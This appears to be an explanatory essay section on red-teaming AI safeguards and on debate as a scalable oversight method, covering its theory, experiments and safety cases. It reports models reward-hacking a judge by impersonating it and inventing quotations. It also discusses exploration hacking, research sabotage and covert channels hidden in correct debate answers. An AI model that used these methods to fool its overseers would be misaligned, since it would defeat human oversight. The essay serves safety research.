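The most serious limit is that an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in every 100,000 prompts that a test might draw. A random test of 10,000 prompts then has a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the developer correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 0.03%. But attackers who together try 300,000 such prompts have a 95% chance of finding a failure. They can then reuse the prompt that caused it as often as they like, with a success rate that may be close to 100%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need far fewer attempts.

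For this reason, defences like those that Nasr and colleagues bypassed can do well in their original tests and still be easy to break. The 3/n rule applies to accidents and fixed lists of attacks. When attackers search for weaknesses, a test in which no attack succeeds shows only that those testers failed with the time, information and incentive they had. A test that offers a $15,000 reward, for example, doesn't show that a system can resist an attacker for whom a jailbreak is worth millions.

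### Attackers who improve after the test

A pass applies only to attacks that existed on the day of the test. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. In 2024, AISI included new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get from a model after its release.

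Anthropic has kept paying people to look for failures. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants in one bounty moved in May 2025 to a new one for the newly released Claude Opus 4. A continuing bounty can let developers learn of an attack before others use it, if the finder prefers the reward to what they could otherwise gain from the attack.

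Finding an attack helps a developer only if it can respond. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can respond while an attack is under way, which the maker of a safe can't. It can watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers once it discovers a weakness. Anthropic deliberately did neither during the public test, which made the attackers' task easier than it would be in practice. The graders also made it easier by telling attackers whether an answer was right, which someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out by trying it.

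The best argument for testing against a limited budget is that if a safeguard takes thousands of hours to break, the company has time to notice the attempts, just as a TL-15 safe gives guards time to arrive. The effort required may also deter the many people who would try something dangerous only if it were easy. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* applies this idea in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses the estimate to calculate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. The developer repeats the calculation after release, so the discovery of an easier attack raises the estimated risk and can prompt a repair.

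The argument is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can't monitor or repair the copies, and users can remove any classifier that came with the model. Resisting a few thousand hours of attack gives little assurance when attackers have years to work on an unchanging system and only one of them has to publish a method.

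## Debate: rules meant to make honesty the strategy that cannot be beaten

Red-teaming works only if somebody can tell a bad answer from a good one. This is difficult when supervisors can't check an AI system's work, such as a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system attack the first one's answer. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing each other, much as Go programs do.

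In debate, the definition's agent is an honest debater, the adversary class is every possible opponent, and the agent loses when the judge rules for a false answer. If honesty beats every opponent, training a system to win should also train it to be honest. Irving and colleagues base this hope on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

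In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never hears about beaches or temperatures. But if both debaters always choose their best statement, the result reflects all the lines they could have taken. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

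This game may have a vacuous solution, which is to answer every question by saying that nobody can settle it. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by admitting ignorance, but only if it can defend that admission against an opponent who claims to know the answer.

### Narrowing a claim to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to explain how a debate can settle a very large claim. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. The rules require Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute, and Alice must split that one.

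| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, and then whether 57 is prime. Since 57 is 3 × 19, Bob wins. If Alice's total is wrong but her counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts is wrong too, so Bob can always dispute a wrong count. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, every challenge would have ended at a true statement. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰ takes only 200 rounds.

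Alice has to commit to a number before Bob chooses where to attack, and this order matters. Irving and colleagues tested the value of commitment using a simple image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and each revealed three of its pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 89% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong digit, accuracy was only 74%. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, so the experiment tested selective evidence and not false statements.

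### What unlimited debaters can settle

To analyse debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. If H sees only a question and one proposed solution, it can settle the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In a debate, H also sees Bob's objections and Alice's replies. Alice's answer to question q wins under optimal play if

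there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1,

where the x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP.

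The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong, and the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for numbers up to 2²⁰⁰. The judge only has to do 200 additions and test one number. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry that real judges may reject a sound argument because they already disagree with its conclusion.

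A 1992 theorem shows that one untrusted system can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this theorem requires a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, so it fails when some steps consult a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, because people can give verdicts without being able to write down the rule they follow. The theorem about debate still holds in that case, which is a reason to use a second debater.

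### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a circuit of a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output must fail to match its inputs, and Bob writes down the number of such a gate. The judge reads that number, which takes about 20 bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. In general, a circuit with s gates requires at most

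log₂(s) + 3

bits of reading. The same trick works for harder questions in PSPACE. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the calculation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict. Bob points to an error in that calculation, and the judge checks only that spot.

The judge can't do much better than this. Even though what the judge reads next may depend on what it has already read, a judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2ᵏ places to look across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a question n bits long, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits. For a million bits, or about 20,000 words of English, the minimum is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 bits are enough for a question of this length, however complex the problem is. That is slightly optimistic, because their formula gives 43 bits if the judge's own calculation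 needs n² gates.

Both numbers are tiny, but the judge can read so little only because Bob has already found the error. The result assumes unlimited debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is true of limited ones.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Writeup* describes tests of debate that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran with people at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions were short but confusing physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One expert argued honestly for the right answer and another argued for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges who didn't know the physics to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes.

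Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers then made the debaters narrow each dispute to a single claim, as in the debate about primes, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right but 5 has been counted twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. The debater can choose whichever meaning avoids the judge's or opponent's current objection.

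Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by allowing cross-examination. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what the honest debater will attack. The copy has to pick a meaning, and the honest debater can then attack whichever part of the argument fails under that meaning. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers had to rely on substitutes, such as going back to the earlier point and replaying the debate.

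Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the next problem. In December 2020, their *Debate update* reported that dishonest debaters could make obfuscated arguments, which have many steps. Only a few of the steps are false, and neither debater knows which ones.

Factoring is a clear example, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. For instance, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, so 15 can't be prime. With a more reliable version of this test, both debaters can know that a large number has factors. The dishonest debater can still claim that it has none by dividing the possible factors into intervals and saying that none of them contains a factor.

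For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.

| Dishonest debater's claim | True or false |
|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 23 | True |
| No factor from 24 to 45 | True |
| No factor from 46 to 67 | True |
| No factor from 68 to 89 | False |

The honest debater can find the false claim here with at most 88 divisions. But the possible factors of RSA-2048, the number in Christiano's example of an input that nobody can produce, have up to 309 digits. Anyone who could always identify the false claim could follow it through smaller and smaller intervals to the factor, and there is no known way for an ordinary computer to find that factor in a reasonable time. An honest debater who guesses has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of reaching it. If the guesses miss, the debate ends with a number that isn't a factor,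 and the judge rules for the liar.

The theorem about unlimited debaters still holds here. A winning reply to the liar exists at every stage, but that doesn't help an honest debater who can't find it. A definition of good play that works between unlimited players can therefore fail between limited ones, even when they are equally strong. Irving and colleagues had hoped that using two copies of the same system would prevent lies that an opponent can't refute, but the liar in this example doesn't need to be stronger than the honest debater.

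The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting any argument that the other side claims has a hidden error. Suppose the honest debater gives a long, correct proof that the test for primes works. The dishonest debater can reply that some step must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which. Long honest arguments would lose if the judge accepted such objections. Ignoring them doesn't work either, because obfuscated arguments would then win.

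Barnes and Christiano didn't think factoring itself would defeat a debate. An honest debater could perhaps convince the judge that errors are much easier to find in a proof about primes than in a claim about factors, so failing to find one in the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, somebody could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no way for a judge to recognise one.

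They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, since the second is false if A is true and the first is false if it isn't. The debater can then defend each claim the same way, using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

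This can happen without any deliberate plan. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes was confident that it does without friction, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and Barnes couldn't find the mistake in it.

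These experiments show that people can make obfuscated arguments about ordinary subjects, but not how often such arguments would win. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rates and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a fairly random search would find its flaws. The argument might be short, or its conclusion might be wrong only if many steps were. For example, if a false conclusion requires errors in at least a fifth of the steps, checking 20 random steps has about a 99% chance of finding one. For such arguments, a second debater may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues prove that a single untrusted system can convince a judge who checks a few human judgements, provided that the final answer would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements changed. They consider this safer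 than relying on two systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. But the method wouldn't work for a legal contract that a single bad clause could ruin.

If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think debate can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, a version of NP in which the judge may flip coins. A patient judge could then settle nearly all the same questions by reading a complete argument, though debate could still save the judge a great deal of reading.

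### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that achieve this saving and protect an honest debater with limited computing power. Their definition requires completeness, which here has nothing to do with preferences and means that an honest debater with a true claim can win. It also requires soundness, which means that no opponent can win while defending a false claim. Either way, the honest side must be able to win in polynomial time, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge may consult human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

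The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the entire argument, in steps small enough for a person to check.
2. Bob points to one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and decides the debate on it.

If Alice's argument has a million steps, an honest Bob can find an error by going through all of them. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to explain difficult claims. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by writing out a test that takes only a few thousand multiplications.

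People often disagree about judgements, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version of debate that uses probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because it has a clear flaw. She must estimate the probability that a person would agree with excluding it, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

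Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument. Suppose that changing every judgement's probability by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of people the judge has to ask then grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol takes about 20 million samples at the disputed step, so a practical version would need much smaller constant factors. If the conclusion is very sensitive to individual judgements, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves nothing.

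The debaters do most of the work, because they must handle the complete argument even though the judge reads almost none of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

An AI system may also reach its answer by shortcuts that people can't follow. The June 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the reasoning that people can check might then be too long to write. If that version needs the square of the number of steps the AI takes, a million steps for the AI become a trillion in the version people can check.

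Alice could write out only the million steps and then expand the one that Bob disputes. If that step also takes a million smaller steps to explain, she writes two million steps in total. But some of the original steps may be claims that neither debater can assess, such as "there is no factor in this interval", so Bob may again know that one of them is false without knowing which to dispute. Theorists have since looked for ways to avoid this problem while still letting debaters expand only part of an argument. In one protocol, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims. Another, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), has worst-case guarantees.

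## Debate between players of limited computing power

An honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because it has to name the false step and can't find it. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, removes this burden. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

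### How a round works

Alice starts by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". Alice earns a small reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
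3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities fills in the answers, which together imply that the current claim is true (1) or false (0).
5. Alice receives

   stake × direction × (implied answer − Bob's earlier probability),

   where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
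6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 30%, but the probabilities he then gives its subclaims imply 80%. On average, Alice gains half the stake if she said 30% was too low and loses half if she said it was too high. She is much like a bookmaker betting against incoherent prices, except that she has to say in advance which way Bob is wrong.

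### One hidden flaw

Suppose Alice uses the factoring trick from the previous section. She says that a large number is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor, but exactly one of them does. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. He can't tell which interval contains the factor, so he gives each of her ten subclaims a 10% chance of being the false one.

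Bob also has to say that exactly one subclaim is false. If he treated the ten as independent, he would put the chance that all are true at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This would contradict his earlier answer of 0, and Alice could profit if she had said that 0 was too low.

Alice now picks an interval. If she can't find the factor either, the subclaim she picks is true nine times out of ten. Suppose the next round is the last, and she says that Bob's 90% is too low. Her average gain, as a fraction of the stake, is

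0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. If she splits the interval into ten again, Bob spreads his 10% doubt over the smaller intervals, so his probability for most of them is off by only 1%. In general, one hidden flaw among q subclaims leaves Bob's probabilities off by about 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

Alice can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. Her initial false answer also earned her nothing, because Bob had given it probability 0. The liar therefore earns almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find.

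### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness in terms of Alice's average payoff. Let d be the number of times the debate can split a claim, and let ρ, defined below, measure how sensitive Alice's arguments are to errors in their subclaims.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and her arguments are stable enough, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
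- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with limited computing power can hold her average payoff to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The margin η shrinks as Bob computes more.

With ρ = 2 and three splits, an honest Alice earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. An Alice who answers only 60% of questions correctly earns at most 0.0375 plus η, so training should push her towards correct answers if η is small enough. These are averages over many questions, and the judge may still get some debates wrong.

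Completeness guarantees that one Alice does well against every Bob. Soundness is weaker because the Bob who does well may depend on which Alice he faces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy.

Bob doesn't need to know the true answers. He only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, a version of the outcome indistinguishability described earlier. He may also use copies of Alice in his own calculations. For a question of length n, his computation is at most proportional to

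q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η².

The bound has an exponential factor because Bob needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and more than a billion for ten, so the bound is useful only if Alice makes very few subclaims in each round. But fewer subclaims usually mean more rounds, which shrink an honest Alice's reward and so require a smaller η. With a ρ of 4 and five splits, that reward is 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of this, 1/η² is about 1.7 billion. For realistic debates, the bound therefore allows Bob's effort to be far greater than Alice's, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

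The proof doesn't give a practical way to build Bob either. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could detect. This requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

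P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

even if the errors occur together in the most damaging way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose eight out of twelve do. If two of those eight were flawed, there would no longer be a majority. To overturn the conclusion while casting as little doubt as possible on each study, a dishonest Bob could say that two of the eight, chosen at random, are flawed. Each of the eight would then have a 1/4 chance of being flawed, and the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study had at most a 1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion would have at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

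By contrast, a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, because an error in one randomly chosen step always ruins it. Alice's list of intervals is the same kind of argument, with a ρ of 10. The protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable, so it errs on the side of rejecting such claims. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments without assuming stability, but an honest Alice may lose if she has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

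Stability prevents a dishonest Bob from avoiding the penalty for his errors by correcting them gradually. Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob's probability for a true claim is 80 percentage points too low. To keep his next answers consistent with it, he must be wrong about at least one subclaim by 20 points or more, and after another split, by at least 5. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so a 5-point error two rounds later carries the same penalty as an 80-point error at the start. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim where Bob is furthest from the truth, and the human judge exposes whatever error remains at the end.

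The original version of the main theorem was wrong because the definition of stability mistakenly used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is to be true given other information. The corrected version limits changes in the overall probability of each subclaim.

### Whether a critic helps the judge

Most experiments have used simpler debates than those in the theory. In 2023 and 2024, researchers often tested debaters who could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that such debates could help judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when judges could read the story. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could see in full. Arnesen,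 Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against themselves rather than only testing existing models, again with the story hidden from the judge.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. For a given gap in skill, weaker overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success fell in every game as the system they oversaw became stronger.

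Elasky and colleagues then tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answer. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. The critic could agree with the answer, and in the comparison condition a consultant defended its own answer, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, which penalises a judge that approves everything.

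| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

A simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish that these differences explain the results.

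Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges seem to have benefited from a second opinion rather than from the back-and-forth that the theory of debate relies on.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both human and model judges. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose which statement they believed before reading the debate, and again afterward.

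| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People | Debate, question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People | Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

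Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable way for people to oversee AI. The result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may only reflect a starting score that was low by chance. They also say that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 gives no support for this.

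Letting judges discuss the debate also had risks. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

### Training debaters to win

Training rewards a debater for whatever persuades the judge, including arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can protect the judge from this exploitation. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as another model's reward. At Google DeepMind, the team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

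Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not win.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
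|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. This is the more useful result because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

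The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. However, a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

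The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and making it answer in under fifty words. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. When the first player was allowed to reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Replies gave no advantage with the stronger judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found.

Another experiment bears on Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the true answers and rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could readily learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to convince this judge.

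Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less computation by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones most likely to win. On 28 questions about coding, logic and formal proofs, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the best critiques as well made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which critics that didn't learn during training were no better than no critic. The difference may be that choosing among ten or twenty samples is much weaker optimization against a judge than a full training run.

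These experiments used a solution and a critique, without the probabilities and repeated splitting of claims in prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on that protocol. They had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long passages, and larger models judge the final subclaims. They trained Bob on those verdicts and rewarded Alice for exposing his errors and reaching correct answers.

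Neither debater learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave them all probabilities near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. Their experiment can't establish this, because models that couldn't split a claim sensibly would do badly under almost any rules. They also used very shallow debates and didn't test obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to prevent. A strong theorem supports the protocol, but it has not yet succeeded in an experiment.

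### From an equilibrium to a safety case

Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, a developer still has to show that training produces it and that the remaining errors are tolerable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need. They consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

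1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Theorems like the one about prover-estimator debate support only the second claim, and they assume that human judges are reliable enough on the questions they decide.

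The first claim is hard to check. Kenton and colleagues compared debaters from different stages of training and found that neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the run. That is consistent with an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy that neither side has tried. Similarly, the Go program still lost to a new adversary after its nine-round arms race.

A debater might also avoid good strategies on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose Bob knows a way to expose a kind of sabotage but never uses it. Training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, so the debates could look stable while the sabotage goes unpunished. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out reliably, but they suggest several partial checks. In one, a developer would hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly fell, this would be some evidence that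 she hadn't been holding back.

The fourth claim restricts where the developer can use the system. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if

largest loss from one decision × number of decisions before retraining

is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad decision can cost at most $10,000 and retraining happens every 100 decisions, up to $1 million is at risk before the system can learn from its errors. In their example, one copy of the system only gives advice and can't run code. Another does research for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, which the developers then reset. The argument doesn't cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single action, because retraining would come too late.

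Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. Later training results support parts of such a case, but only for mathematics problems whose answers researchers can check.

### What a correct debate can conceal

The guarantees of debate protect only against wrong answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can win with a correct answer and still use the debate for another purpose. For example, suppose many pieces of evidence could show that a bridge is unsafe. A debater arguing this could choose the ones that also suggest neglected maintenance. The judge would correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but would also form a belief about who is to blame, which nobody has debated.

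Even a simple search can reveal extra information. Suppose a warehouse contains 40 faulty parts, 30 in one half and 10 in the other, and the task is to find one. A program checks parts at random and reports the first faulty one it finds. The report is always correct, but 75% of the time the part comes from the half with more faults, so its location is evidence of which half that is. A debater could also send a secret "yes" or "no" while still reporting correctly, by checking one half slightly more often for "yes" and the other for "no".

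Holland and colleagues analyse this problem in the earlier debate protocol where Alice estimates how likely people are to agree with each judgement. The judge has to tolerate small errors, because even honest estimates are imprecise. Alice can therefore raise every estimate by a small amount Δ if a secret is "yes" and lower it by Δ if the secret is "no". In the least sensitive case they consider, where K is 1, any Δ below 1/2,400 leaves her chance of winning almost unchanged. Over T steps, the information revealed about the secret grows at least in proportion to

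Δ² × T

until the whole secret is out. With a Δ of about 1/2,400, this product reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps, so this particular channel may be very slow. Debaters who write in ordinary language can also choose their examples, wording and order, which probably gives them far more room, but Holland and colleagues didn't test language models.

A proposed partial remedy lets Bob object if Alice's recent estimates are consistently too high or too low, even when no single estimate is far enough off to challenge. Averaging over 256 steps would catch a shift of 1/2,400. If Alice shifted her estimates by that much, she would win at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim would still win at least 60%. The judge has to do more checking to settle these objections. The remedy also detects only a drift in one direction, so Alice could probably avoid it by alternately raising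 and lowering her estimates in a prearranged pattern.
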